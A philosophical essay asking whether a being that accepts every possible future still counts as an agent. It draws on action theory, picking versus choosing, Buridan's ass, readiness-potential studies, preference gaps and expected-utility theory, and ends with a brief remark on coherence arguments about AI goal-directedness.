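# Agency, Commitment and Indifference: Is a Being That Accepts Every Possible Future Still an Agent?

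## What does it mean to be an agent, and to accept every possible future?

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act. If a gust of wind knocks a woman to the ground, her fall is something that happens to her, but getting up again is something she does. Philosophers of action try to explain this difference, though biologists, psychologists, decision theorists and computer scientists now use the notion of an agent too. People mostly agree about which events are actions, but disagree about what makes them actions. Some philosophers think an agent must have limits on what it can will, some think it must commit itself to principles or plans, and some require only that it act for a purpose.

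A being that accepts every possible future is a hard case for these accounts. It is tempting to deny that it has any agency, since nothing it does could make things better or worse by its own standards, but about as tempting to call it an ordinary agent that happens not to mind what occurs.

In a simple example, a pilot has a sound boat with plenty of fuel and can steer it to any of eight harbours. Someone on the quay asks which one she is heading for. "Any of them will do," she says, and some hours later she docks at harbour five.

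### The standard conception of action

Most discussion starts from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception of action, which goes back to the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. It holds that intentional action is the basic notion, from which all other action derives, and that acting intentionally is closely connected to acting for a reason.

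Suppose you come home, turn on the light and so alert a burglar. You meant to turn on the light and knew nothing about the burglar. For Anscombe and Davidson this is one event with two descriptions, and it is an action of yours because you did it intentionally under at least one of them. So alerting the burglar is something you did, though not on purpose. (Other philosophers count two actions here, one of which generates the other. Intentional action still comes first.)

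In an essay first published in 1971 and collected in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) applies the test to three cases of spilled coffee. In the first, a man spills his coffee on purpose. In the second, he spills it believing it is tea. He did not intentionally spill coffee, but he did intentionally empty the cup, so the spilling is still his action. In the third, somebody jiggles his hand. We can still say that he spilled the coffee, but he did nothing that was intentional under any description, so he is not the agent. On this account, how an event is described affects whether it is intentional but not whether it is an action. Davidson was not fully satisfied with this result, because it identifies cases of agency by appeal to intention, which he thought was the more obscure notion.

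The pilot's case depends a good deal on how closely intentional action is tied to reasons. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) distinguishes intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person was unaware of doing it, or if the movement was involuntary, like the jerk of the body on falling asleep. It does apply when the answer is "For no particular reason". Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, cites Anscombe's comparison with asking how much money she has in her pocket, which is still a good question when the answer is "None". Singh concludes that, for Anscombe, people can act intentionally without acting for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead attributes to Anscombe and the early Davidson the view that acting intentionally and acting for a reason are the same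 thing. Anscombe's own section summaries fit Singh's reading better.

Anscombe added a restriction, however. If "For no particular reason" were the only answer to the question "Why?", there would be no such question, and no intentional action either. The pilot does have other answers. She has no particular reason for choosing harbour five, but she turned the helm to port because harbour five lies that way, and she put out because she has a cargo to land. A being that gave the no-reason answer to everything would be in a worse position. But Anscombe's point concerns the practice of asking and answering as a whole, so applying it to a single being among others who do have reasons takes a further argument.

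Davidson also held a causal theory, which the standard conception does not require. On this theory, the desire and belief that make up the reason for an action also cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with Larry, who goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Larry might also want a cream soda and believe that the barber sells it, yet not go for that reason. Davidson's explanation is that the desire for a haircut was the real reason because it caused him to go. The desire must also cause the action in the right way. A climber might want to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought might unnerve him so badly that his grip loosens. His desire fits the movement and causes it, but loosening his grip is not an action.

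A being for which no future is better than any other seems to have no desires of this sort, so it would not be an agent if agency requires them. Carl Ginet, Timothy O'Connor and E. J. Lowe instead locate agency in a power to initiate action, which an agent may use spontaneously, for no reason and without prior intent. Their critics object that this leaves the agent's control unexplained. An older alternative comes from the *Daode Jing*, whose ideal, on one reading, is *wuwei*, a way of acting that is neither involuntary nor directed at a goal.

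### Three levels of agency

Part of the disagreement comes from people having different levels of agency in mind.

A bacterium that swims toward food is a minimal agent. It regulates its interactions with its surroundings by its own standard: whether its actions help it survive. It needs no beliefs or intentions to do this. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde contrast this kind of agency with cases such as drifting on the currents of a pond.

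Intentional agency is the capacity to act on intentions, usually for reasons. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, describes a hungry cat that stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog, breaks off and lies down in the sun to see whether the dog will go away. The cat has desires, takes in new information and changes course in response. O'Brien contrasts her with an imagined bee that senses nectar and keeps trying to fly to it, even when there is evidence that something insuperable is in the way. O'Brien would count the cat as an intentional agent even though she probably does not think of the dog as a *reason* to retreat.

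Self-governance is the capacity to direct one's motives and conduct by standards one accepts as one's own. For example, a man might badly want revenge on a colleague but have a settled policy of giving that wish no weight when he decides how to treat her. Michael Bratman thinks such a policy represents the agent's own standpoint. Harry Frankfurt similarly distinguished persons from other agents by whether they care which of their motives prevails.

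A being may have one level of agency without the next. The bacterium has no intentions, and the cat does not review her motives. O'Brien's examples of intentional agents who are not fully autonomous include young children and adults acting under duress. It is therefore risky to conclude that a being is not an agent because it lacks a higher level. Alfred Mele pressed this point against David Velleman, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Velleman had argued that the causal theory leaves the agent out, because a person can disown the desires that move her. Mele answered that such a person does take part in her action, though defectively. Likewise, proving that a wholly accepting being cannot govern itself would not settle whether it acts.

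Another drawback of starting from the human case is that philosophers who take intentional agency as their model find it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency, as Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency*.

### Having the capacity and using it

A person can have the capacity to act without exercising it. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, gives the example of people who are temporarily unconscious. If a spasm moves a man's arm, he is still an agent in the sense that he is the kind of creature that can act, but he is not the agent of that movement. So if someone drifts through life for years, the drifting alone does not show whether she has lost the capacity to act or is just not using it.

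A being can also exercise agency while drifting. On Ferrero's view, a sailor who lets the wind fill her sails does so, provided she monitors events and is ready to step in if they need correcting. Barandiaran and colleagues give a similar example of a bird that lets the wind carry it and steers with very small movements.

Now suppose the pilot takes her hands off the helm and lets the tide carry her to one of the eight harbours. She is supervising the voyage if she would grab the helm to avoid the rocks. But if she would accept the rocks too, it is hard to see what she could be watching for. She keeps the capacity, since she could still turn the helm, but it is much less clear whether drifting in that state ever counts as using it.

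### Three meanings of "constraint"

Writers often connect agency with constraint, and the word covers at least three different things.

There may be limits on what an agent can will. A pilot, for example, might be unable to bring herself to leave a passenger behind on a sandbank, however late she was running. Someone could define agency by such limits and say that a being is an agent only if there is something it cannot will, because otherwise its will could go anywhere and it would stand for nothing.

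A commitment can constrain an agent by limiting which options she will consider. If the pilot has promised to bring the mail to harbour two, she stops considering the other seven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes long-term plans and commitments as constraining human agency in this sense. A commitment is a settled attitude, such as a plan, a principle or a lasting concern, that restricts later choices. The matching definition of an agent would be a being whose commitments narrow the options it considers.

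Limits on the will and on deliberation apply to the agent, while a third kind applies to the world and concerns which futures are likely given what the agent does. Once the pilot steers for harbour five, she will probably arrive there and probably not at the others. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) builds a definition of agency on this idea. It first requires a stable unit for which "action" is well defined, and then requires that different choices open to that unit change the distribution of futures outside it. A system with only one possible action can look busy and still have no control. *Agency from a causal perspective* has similar requirements, and gives the example of Mr Jones, who affects how green his grass becomes by turning his sprinkler on or leaving it off.

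The pilot easily passes a test of this third kind, since different settings of the helm take her to different harbours. Whether she minds where she ends up is irrelevant. She has more difficulty meeting a definition based on limits on deliberation, at least until she settles on harbour five and sticks to it. Even then, one could argue about whether she has committed herself to anything. Her remark on the quay is no evidence either way about limits on her will, because she was talking about harbours, and what she cannot bring herself to do may have nothing to do with them.

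### Five ways to accept every future

"Any of them will do" is ambiguous in its own right. An outcome is a way things may turn out, described apart from the act that brings it about. With that in hand, the pilot could mean any of the following:

1. She ranks all eight harbours as exactly equal. Someone who ranks *all* possible outcomes this way is totally indifferent.
2. She has no ranking of the harbours, not even one that makes them equal. Between any two of them there is a preferential gap.
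3. She prefers one of the harbours, but does not act on the preference.
4. She is at peace with whatever comes. This is acceptance, and it is compatible with having preferred something else.
5. She is willing to do anything at all.

Someone who ranks things as equal cannot also have no ranking of them, because "equal" is itself a ranking. A pilot who has compared the harbours on price, shelter and company and found them exactly equal is in a different position from one who cannot compare them. A third pilot, who likes harbour two best but goes elsewhere, is in a different position from both. Davidson took related cases seriously. He thought people do act against their own best judgement, because the reason someone considers best need not be the one with the most causal force.

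Acceptance is compatible with almost any preferences. The pilot can want to reach harbour two, steer for it with all her skill, be driven to harbour seven by a storm, and be content. Conversely, a pilot can be indifferent without being at peace. She can rank all eight harbours as equal and still dread every one of them, because an equal ranking leaves open how good or bad they are.

Being willing to do anything is an attitude towards acts, not a ranking of outcomes. A smuggler who has to reach harbour two tonight may be prepared to lie, ram the customs boat or drown a witness, but she is far from indifferent about where she lands. A pilot who ranks all eight harbours equally may still refuse to throw a passenger overboard on the way to any of them.

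If the pilot's indifference were total, she would rank the outcomes in which the passenger drowns level with those in which he lives. Whether she could still refuse may depend on her reason for refusing. If she refused only because she cared what happened to him, she would no longer have that motive, but if she refused on a principle about what she herself may do, it is not obvious that her ranking of outcomes would affect it. Someone might object that "the pilot killed a man" is also part of the outcome, in which case the answer depends heavily on how strictly we exclude acts from the description of outcomes.

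The pilot on the quay is far from totally indifferent. She has a cargo to land, and presumably she minds whether the boat sinks. To accept every possible future, she would have to accept sinking or never leaving the quay, as well as the destinations she already finds acceptable.

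## Can someone act when nothing favours one option over another?

The pilot had no reason to prefer harbour five to the other seven, yet she steered there, and no observer would have thought she arrived by accident. Similarly, a shopper who wants tomato soup takes one of forty identical tins from a shelf without preferring it to the others.

### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" in their 1977 paper *Picking and Choosing*. They said that a person *chooses* when "the differences in one's preferences" determine which option she takes (quoted in Sunstein, *Picking vs. Choosing*). If she has no preference among the options and takes one anyway, she *picks*.

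One standard example is a shopper choosing between identical tins on a supermarket shelf. Champagne (2015) points out in *Don't Be an Ass* that real shelves often favour some products slightly, because firms pay for the conspicuous spots. But two tins can still be equally close to the shopper's hand, and in any case the example requires only that she prefer neither.

In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit (1985) illustrates the conditions for picking with a bowl of candies. You may have only one, so you need to select. You take the candies to be identical, so you have no grounds for choosing one over another. And you would rather have one than none, so you have a reason not to decline them all. The pilot's case will depend on this last condition.

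Ullmann-Margalit calls such decisions "small" only because the preferences are symmetrical, and the stakes can still be very high. Suppose the pilot must leave harbour by one of two channels. She knows that one is mined, but not which. She cares a great deal about what happens, but she has as much reason to take the left channel as the right.

Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, thinks flipping a coin is fine for choosing between two equally good flavours of ice cream, but is less sure about it when a lot is at stake, as when someone is deciding whether to have a child. In a case like that, it might be better to put off the decision and hope that the tie is only apparent. This seems right when waiting does little harm. The pilot might do well to anchor until somebody can tell her where the mines are, but only because she cares about not hitting one.

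### Buridan's ass

Some philosophers have doubted that anyone can pick one option when nothing favours it over another. If a hungry ass stands exactly midway between two equally good bales of hay, it has as much reason to go to one as to the other. So if it can move only when something favours one bale, it will stand there until it starves.

The story takes its name from the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, though the theologian al-Ghazali had earlier described a man faced with two equally tempting dates. Al-Ghazali argued that the man could still choose one, and that anyone who studies choice must therefore admit a quality whose nature is to differentiate between two similar things.

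Leibniz denied that anyone can act when nothing favours one option over another. He held that nothing happens without a sufficient reason, and that small perceptions always incline the will one way, even when we feel evenly balanced. Descartes allowed that people sometimes feel indifferent, but called this the lowest grade of freedom and blamed it on a lack of knowledge. According to Champagne, Spinoza went further and doubted whether someone unable to choose between two equal options would still count as a person. A similar doubt arises about a being that accepts every future, though the man in Spinoza's example differs from such a being because he still wants to eat.

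One way to save the ass is to deny that the bales are ever equal. The statistician Bruno de Finetti thought that apparently equal cases differ in ways that we do not know about or that do not affect the result. For instance, one tin of soup might weigh a fraction of a gram more than the next. Champagne replies that a shopper can always collect more data, and that at some point either the match is perfect or she stops caring. Even if one tin is slightly heavier, the extra weight cannot be her reason for taking it if she neither knows nor cares about it.

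A better reply is that the ass has no reason to go to the left bale rather than the right, but doesn't need one. Hunger gives it a reason to eat, and it can eat only by going to one of the bales, so it has an excellent reason to go to one or the other. Why it ate and why it ate from the left are separate questions. The argument for paralysis assumes that the ass cannot eat if reasons cannot answer the second.

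Something still has to settle which bale it goes to. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, says that when reasons leave several options open, the agent must fall back on "a causal process unrelated to reasons". The shopper's hand might go to the tin that caught the light, or she might habitually reach to the right. Stone distinguishes picking from several similar cases. If she suddenly fancies the tin with the torn label, she is acting on a brute desire. If she has a hunch that it will taste better, she thinks there is a difference, even if she couldn't say what it is. She might also toss a coin, but then she has to decide which tin is heads. She can't keep tossing coins forever to decide that, so at some stage she will probably pick.

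Champagne objects to this kind of causal explanation. The social theorist Jon Elster had suggested that people pick whichever option stands out perceptually, and Champagne replies that adding such a cause turns picking into choosing. That does not seem to follow from the 1977 definition, under which a person chooses when differences in her *preferences* settle what she takes. She can reach for a sunlit tin because it stands out, without preferring sunlit tins. Champagne thinks it is at least as plausible that people have a separate power to pick. Perhaps they do, but the ass does not need such a power to eat.

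### Brain activity before arbitrary decisions

Neuroscientists have looked for a process of the kind Stone describes. Much of their work concerns the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage that electrodes on the scalp detect before a voluntary movement. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist or move a hand whenever they felt like it, and found that the readiness potential began before the participants reported having decided to move. Nothing depended on when they moved, yet some took the finding to mean that the brain decides unconsciously and the feeling of deciding comes too late to matter.

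Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared decisions like these with ones that had consequences. They recruited 20 Caltech students and Pasadena residents who were active in social causes, and analysed data from 18. Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much they would like to support each of 50 non-profit organisations with a $1,000 donation. Then, in each of 360 trials, they saw a pair of the organisations and pressed a key with the left or right hand.

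In half of the trials, the key a participant pressed determined which organisation might receive $1,000. A lottery at the end decided which choice the researchers would fund. In the other half, both organisations stood to receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed. The screen and the movements were nearly the same in both, and occasional memory tests gave participants an incentive to read the names even when their choice made no difference.

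Participants took 2.3 seconds on average when the decision mattered and 1.0 when it did not. Their choices matched their earlier ratings in 91% of consequential trials and 52% of arbitrary ones, which is close to chance. But when participants had rated the two causes far apart, they chose their favourite in 54% of arbitrary trials, so a few people may have had trouble ignoring their preferences.

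Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before arbitrary decisions, but before consequential ones it did not differ significantly from zero. This alone doesn't show that the potential was absent, and their first Bayesian test was inconclusive. A second test, which measured the voltage against a baseline just before the movement, favoured absence by about three to one. The voltage sloped significantly downward in 14 of the 18 participants before arbitrary decisions and in 5 before consequential ones. A later signal, more closely tied to preparing one hand rather than the other, was the same in both conditions.

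To explain the difference, they built a model in which a decision is a race between two running totals, one for each key. At each time step, a total *x* changes by (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* plus random noise. *I* is a steady push toward responding, *k* is a leak that pulls the total back more strongly as it grows, and the first total to reach a threshold wins. For consequential decisions with an obvious favourite, the push was 0.23 toward the favourite and 0.06 toward the other cause. For the corresponding arbitrary decisions, the pushes were 0.24 and 0.21, with more noise, so noise played a large part in determining which hand moved. On this model, averaging random fluctuations backwards from the moment they cross the threshold produces the readiness potential.

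If this is right, it is a fairly concrete example of a causal process unrelated to reasons. But the model's fit is not direct evidence that noise drives these movements. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023) calls the evidence for the role of random fluctuations "so far only indirect".

The finding about the readiness potential has not held up well either. Pech, Caspar and colleagues (2025), including Maoz, found the opposite in *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition*. Fifty participants squeezed handgrips to choose between options, earning money in some trials and nothing in others. The readiness potential was stronger before the rewarded decisions. The evidence was modest, favouring a difference by factors of only about two to four, depending on the comparison.

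The tasks differed in ways that might explain the conflict. Pech and colleagues made people wait at least a second before responding, and paid the participants themselves instead of a charity. They also review three other experiments, none of which found a significant difference:

- Verbaarschot and colleagues (2019) compared people trying to save a cartoon whale with people playing a version of the game that had no such goal.
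- Blignaut and colleagues (2022) asked for moral judgements, and falsely told some participants that real criminal trials would use them.
- Nann and colleagues (2019) compared a 192-metre bungee jump with a jump of one metre.

Pech and colleagues caution that these studies may have been too small to detect a difference, and that their statistics could not show that there was none. So nobody can yet say with much confidence whether or how the readiness potential differs between picking and choosing.

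Even if noise settled which key a participant pressed, picking could still be action, because she pressed a key for a reason. She had agreed to take part, and either key would do. Participants in the 2025 study also reported considerable volition in the arbitrary trials, with a typical score of about 70, compared with about 75 when there was money to be won. *Evidence of change of intention in picking situations* goes further and describes people as forming, and sometimes changing, an *intention* about which button to press when the alternatives are on a par. The standard conception of action requires an intention of some kind, and this is one.

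### From one shelf to everything

All of these people had some reason to press a key, just as the shopper had a reason to take a tin. They were indifferent only between the options in front of them, and they faced those options because of a preference about something else.

To make the pilot completely indifferent, we have to remove such preferences. Suppose she no longer cares about her cargo, or about whether she docks or drifts. As long as she still minds sinking, she can pick whether to pass a rock dead ahead on the left or the right. Now suppose she loses that preference too, along with any others she has.

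She no longer meets Ullmann-Margalit's conditions, because she does not prefer taking one of the options to taking none. The best reply to Buridan's argument is that the ass had a reason to go to one bale or the other. This reply does not apply to her, because going nowhere is just as good as going to any harbour.

Drifting is also an option, and nothing favours it over steering. If she needs a reason to prefer steering before she can steer, she also needs a reason to prefer drifting before she can decide to drift. So the argument shows at most that she will not *choose* either, not that she will sit still. What her body does in the meantime depends on causes, and her muscles might well stay slack because that takes no effort.

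A totally indifferent pilot might also turn the helm without having preferred to. In the model that Maoz and colleagues used, the push *I* partly represents the demand to respond, which came from the task. For a being that doesn't care whether it responds, we might set the push to zero. Random noise would still eventually carry one of the totals over the threshold. This is an extrapolation, since the model was fitted to people who had agreed to press keys.

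When noise determines which tin the shopper takes, her wanting soup still explains why she took a tin. But if noise also determines whether the pilot moves at all, nothing she wants explains any part of the movement, and it starts to resemble a twitch rather than something she did.

The defender of her agency can say that what she picks is a destination, not a muscle movement. Once she has picked harbour five, she has a reason for each turn of the helm, even if she has none for the pick itself. Her movements would then be organised around an end, as a twitch is not. (Whether she would have any reason to stick to that end an hour later is a question about plans, and a hard one.)

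This seems coherent, but it doesn't explain why the pilot would form an intention in the first place. The shopper forms an intention to take a tin because she wants soup. On Davidson's causal theory, the pilot would also need a desire, and she has no suitable one. If agents have a basic power to initiate action for no reason, as Ginet, O'Connor and Lowe think, she could use that power. The main question is therefore whether a being can settle on an end that it does not want at all. We can't answer this from ordinary cases of picking, since people who pick a tin do want soup.

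### Acting with no end in view

Idle actions look like better evidence, because they seem to lack even a background purpose. A man drums his fingers on the counter while he waits for the kettle to boil. If someone asks why, he says "no reason", and he isn't hiding anything.

Some movements seem purposeless only when we consider them apart from the longer action they belong to. *Free will and neurosurgical resections of the supplementary motor area* gives the example of someone walking down a corridor to a morning meeting. If you asked him whether he had just put his left foot forward voluntarily, he would probably say yes. If you asked when he had decided to, he might say it was when he woke up that morning and decided not to call in sick. He never deliberated about the foot, but the step has a purpose because it is part of walking to the meeting.

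The drumming isn't part of a longer action. He isn't doing it to boil the water or to practise for a concert. Anscombe's test counts it as intentional if he knows he is doing it, but not if he hadn't noticed until somebody asked. Even then, it seems less like something that happened to him than a hiccup would. So an action does not need a *further* end, and anyone who denies that the pilot can act merely because her movements lead to nothing she is after must also deny that drumming one's fingers is an action.

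But the man may have felt like drumming. If so, he had a brute desire, which Stone distinguishes from picking, and for a moment he preferred drumming to keeping his hand still. The pilot never has such a preference. If she felt like swinging the helm from side to side, she would prefer a future in which she did, and her indifference would no longer be total.

He would also stop if the noise woke the baby. This is much of what makes his drumming different from a tic, which can carry on however much he minds it. The pilot might be physically able to stop swinging the helm, and might even stop, but she would do so as idly as she started, never because it was bothering someone or because the boat was about to hit the quay.

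Perhaps some finger-drumming comes from no wish at all and is still the man's own doing because he can start and stop it. If so, the pilot could swing her helm all afternoon and be acting the whole time. But a clear example is hard to find, because everyone who has drummed their fingers also wanted things, and would have stopped to get some of them.

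## Can indifference be told apart from having no preferences?

A pilot who ranks all eight harbours as equal and a pilot who has no ranking of them can both pick harbour five. A fairly good test can tell these two states of mind apart in people with ordinary wants. But it relies on the person wanting something, so it doesn't work on a being that is indifferent to everything.

### Ties and gaps

Decision theorists usually start from a single relation, weak preference. They write *x* ≽ *y* to mean that the agent ranks *x* at least as high as *y*. Between any two outcomes there are then four possibilities:

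| *x* ≽ *y*? | *y* ≽ *x*? | The agent's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for *x*, written *x* ≻ *y* |
| no | yes | strict preference for *y*, written *y* ≻ *x* |
| yes | yes | indifference, written *x* ~ *y* |
| no | no | a preferential gap |

An agent's preferences are *complete* if they contain no gaps. They are *transitive* if *x* ≽ *z* whenever *x* ≽ *y* and *y* ≽ *z*. A totally indifferent agent has *x* ≽ *y* for every pair of outcomes, so her preferences are both complete and transitive. At the other extreme, an agent with a total gap does not rank any outcome against any other, but like the indifferent agent, she has no strict preferences.

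The usual rule of rational choice is to take an option that is at least as good as every alternative, but when there are gaps, there may be no such option. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, illustrate this with a choice between an apple, a pear and an orange. The pear is better than the orange, but the apple is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to either of them. No fruit is at least as good as both of the others, so the rule forbids all three. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker rule, which allows an option unless some alternative is better. This permits the apple and the pear.

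A totally indifferent pilot may steer anywhere under both Sen's rule and the usual rule. A pilot with a total gap in preferences may also steer anywhere under Sen's rule, but has no rational choice under the usual rule.

### The one-euro test

Suppose the pilot prefers neither harbour 3 nor harbour 5, and we want to know whether this is a tie or a gap. The harbourmaster at harbour 3 offers one euro to any boat that docks there. The pilot likes money, so she prefers harbour 3 with the euro (call it 3⁺) to harbour 3 without it.

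If she was indifferent between 3 and 5, she must prefer 3⁺, which is 3 with the euro added, to 5. She has 3⁺ ≽ 3 and 3 ≽ 5, so by transitivity 3⁺ ≽ 5. If she also had 5 ≽ 3⁺, then, since 3 ≽ 5, she would have 3 ≽ 3⁺, which contradicts her wanting the euro. So 3⁺ ≻ 5, and the same argument works for adding anything else she wants, however small.

A preference gap can remain even after a euro is added to one option. Perhaps her sister lives near harbour 3, while harbour 5 has the better shipyard, and she can't say how to weigh one against the other. An extra euro on one side hardly helps her decide. If she still prefers neither harbour, she was not indifferent to begin with. But if the euro does settle her choice, she may have been indifferent, or the gap may have been narrow enough for one euro to close.

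Andersson and Herlitz credit the test to the philosopher Joseph Raz, who proposed it in 1986 for comparing the value of options. They note that a similar argument about preferences goes back to the 1950s. In their example, someone finds neither a week in Iceland nor a week in Seoul better, and a slightly better meal on the flight to Iceland does not change this.

The difference can cost the pilot money. If she has a gap between 3⁺ and 5, and another between 5 and 3, she might swap 3⁺ for 5 and later swap 5 for 3. She never accepts something she ranks below what she gives up, yet she ends up a euro poorer. A pilot indifferent between 3 and 5 would refuse the first swap.

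Not everyone agrees that the test reveals a gap. The pilot might have a definite preference without knowing it. The philosopher John Broome thinks hard comparisons like these are vague, so that it is indeterminate which harbour is better, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

Ruth Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but denies that this makes them incomparable. On her view they are "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare in value. Her argument starts with a novelist and a poet, neither of whom is better than the other. Suppose we make the novelist slightly worse in one respect, and keep doing so until he is plainly worse than the poet, and therefore comparable with the poet. Now we undo the changes one at a time. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable,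 so the original novelist must also be comparable with the poet.

Andersson and Herlitz note that several philosophers have questioned this argument. One reason to doubt it is that its main premise resembles that of the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if it never did, a single grain would be a heap.

Parity concerns how good things are, while a preferential gap is a fact about somebody's attitudes. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis, two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. So a reader could firmly prefer the poet, with no gap in her preferences, without making a mistake. Similarly, if the pilot is indifferent between two harbours, it doesn't follow that they are equally good or that she ought to be indifferent between them.

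### An experiment with gift cards

Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, looked for indifference and missing preferences in the choices of 282 people at a laboratory in St Andrews. Participants chose among six bundles, each made up of two £10 gift cards for local shops, cafés and restaurants. They saw 50 different menus of two, three or four bundles and could tick as many bundles on each as they liked.

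Half of the participants had to tick at least one bundle every time. The other half could instead select "I'm not choosing now", which cost 30p.

The rewards gave people a reason to answer honestly. Each participant began with £2.40, and at the end a random draw selected one of the menus. Those who had ticked only some of its bundles could take one of these and keep all their cash, but switching to a bundle they had not ticked cost them £1.20. Those who had ticked everything received a bundle at random. Anyone with a favourite therefore risked missing it by ticking everything, while anyone who was indifferent lost nothing by doing so.

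Gerasimou compared each person's choices with the choices that every possible ranking of the six bundles would produce, including rankings with gaps. Each person's score was the smallest number of their 50 decisions that would have to change to match one of these rankings perfectly. Gerasimou treated scores of ten or less as a reasonable fit. Simulated participants who ticked boxes at random never scored below 18.

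To separate ties from gaps, we need an assumption about what people do when they face a gap. In one of the models, people choose only when some bundle is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defer. A person who is indifferent between two bundles then ticks both or neither whenever both are on the menu. If she has a gap between them, she never ticks either while the other is on the menu.

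In another model, people follow Sen's rule and tick every bundle except those that are worse than some alternative. This makes the distinction between indifference and having no preference less secure, because people would tick exactly the same bundles if every tie were replaced with a gap.

Gerasimou excluded nine people, for reasons that matter below. Of the remaining 273, 154 (56%) fitted one of the models reasonably well. Among these 154:

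- 97 (63%) fitted complete preferences best, and 57 (37%) fitted preferences with gaps.
- 110 (71%) had at least one tie between different bundles.
- 36 of the 57 people with gaps also had ties, so indifference and indecision can exist side by side in one person.

Among people whose choices could be fitted well, preferences with gaps gave the best fit for 45 of the 78 who could defer choosing, but for only 12 of the 76 who could not. A researcher who makes people choose will therefore probably miss many of their gaps. The figures may also understate gaps because Gerasimou counted people as having complete preferences when complete preferences and preferences with gaps fitted their choices equally well.

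Gerasimou excluded nine people, five who had deferred at every menu and four who had ticked every bundle on every menu, and called their behaviour "completely uninformative". That judgement is sensible in a study of gift cards, since they may just have been bored. But of all the participants, the five behaved most like someone with a total gap in preferences, and the four most like someone with total indifference.

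### When the euro is not welcome

The one-euro test works only if the pilot prefers 3⁺ to 3. If she is totally indifferent, she ranks 3⁺ level with 3, and therefore level with 5. So the euro leaves her preferring neither harbour, just as it would if she had a gap.

Even if we promised her a million euros at harbour 3, or threatened to sink her boat at harbour 5, she would still rank the two harbours equally. Raz's test requires an option that is better than one of the original pair but not better than the other. For her, and for a pilot with a total gap, no option is better than any other, so we cannot run the test on either of them.

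Gerasimou's design would not work on her either. She could tick every bundle on each menu, tick one at random, or defer, and any of these would suit her. She might also change her mind at the end and lose £1.20, which would suit her too. The experiment can distinguish indifference between bundles from the lack of a preference because nearly everybody wants the gift cards and the cash.

We could ask her whether she has compared the outcomes and found them equal. But she has no more reason to tell the truth than to say whatever comes into her head. If she is truthful out of habit, her answer could still be good evidence, but we would then be relying on what we know about how she forms her answers rather than on what she does to get what she wants.

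It might help to know what she thinks before she sets out. If she compares the harbours and concludes that they are equally good, this suggests a tie. If she never compares them, or tries and gives up, it suggests a gap. However, a being that cares about nothing has no obvious motive to make the comparison, so such evidence may be rare.

### A utility function that fits everything

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms ranks her options as if she were maximising expected utility. The options are *lotteries*, which give each outcome some probability. Total indifference satisfies all of the axioms:

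- **Completeness.** She ranks every lottery against every other, since she ranks them all level.
- **Transitivity.** If *L* ≽ *M* and *M* ≽ *N*, then *L* ≽ *N*, because *L* ≽ *N* is always true.
- **Continuity.** If *L* ≻ *M* ≻ *N*, some mixture of *L* and *N* must be exactly as good as *M*. She never has *L* ≻ *M*, so there is nothing to violate.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, must not change how they compare. They tie before the mixing and after it.

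Her utility function is therefore a constant: *u*(*o*) = *c* for every outcome *o*. Now take any policy π, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. Its expected utility is

Σ *P*(*o* | π) · *u*(*o*) = *c* · Σ *P*(*o* | π) = *c*,

since the probabilities add up to 1. Every policy gets the same score, so every policy is optimal. The pilot can steer to harbour five, drift onto the rocks, or pay a euro to exchange one berth for another and then pay again to go back. None of it counts as a mistake by her own standard.

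A pilot with a total preference gap, who neither prefers any option to another nor is indifferent between them, might act exactly like a pilot who is indifferent between all options. But her preferences violate completeness, so under the axioms she counts as defective and the indifferent pilot as perfectly rational, even though no observer could tell them apart.

A constant utility function also fits the behaviour of things that clearly aren't agents. A log that floats into harbour five maximises a constant function, because every outcome does. The pilot's arrival at harbour five is consistent with total indifference, but any alternative would have been too, so seeing her arrive there doesn't support the claim that she is totally indifferent.

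The AI researcher Rohin Shah made a related argument in 2018, in a debate about whether very capable AI systems would have to pursue goals. He argued that for any pattern of behaviour, we can construct a utility function which that behaviour maximises. Suppose a voyage lasts 100 steps. At each step, we give the pilot one point if she does what she would actually do in that situation, and none otherwise. Her actual behaviour earns all 100 points, and any departure from it earns fewer.

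Shah applied this to a robot that constantly twitches. The robot maximises a function that rewards exactly those twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes from this that being coherent does not imply being goal-directed, unless "goal-directed" covers all behaviour.

So at least two utility functions fit anything the pilot does, and they describe her in opposite ways. If her utility is constant, she does not care about any of it, whereas if she has Shah's kind of utility function, she has done what she most wanted at every step.

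Shah's function, however, assigns value to whole histories, including the acts in them, so it is ruled out if utility may depend only on outcomes. Under that restriction, a pilot who passes through the same harbour twice and burns fuel in between could not get credit just for having gone round in that particular circle. The constant function is still allowed, because it depends on neither acts nor outcomes.

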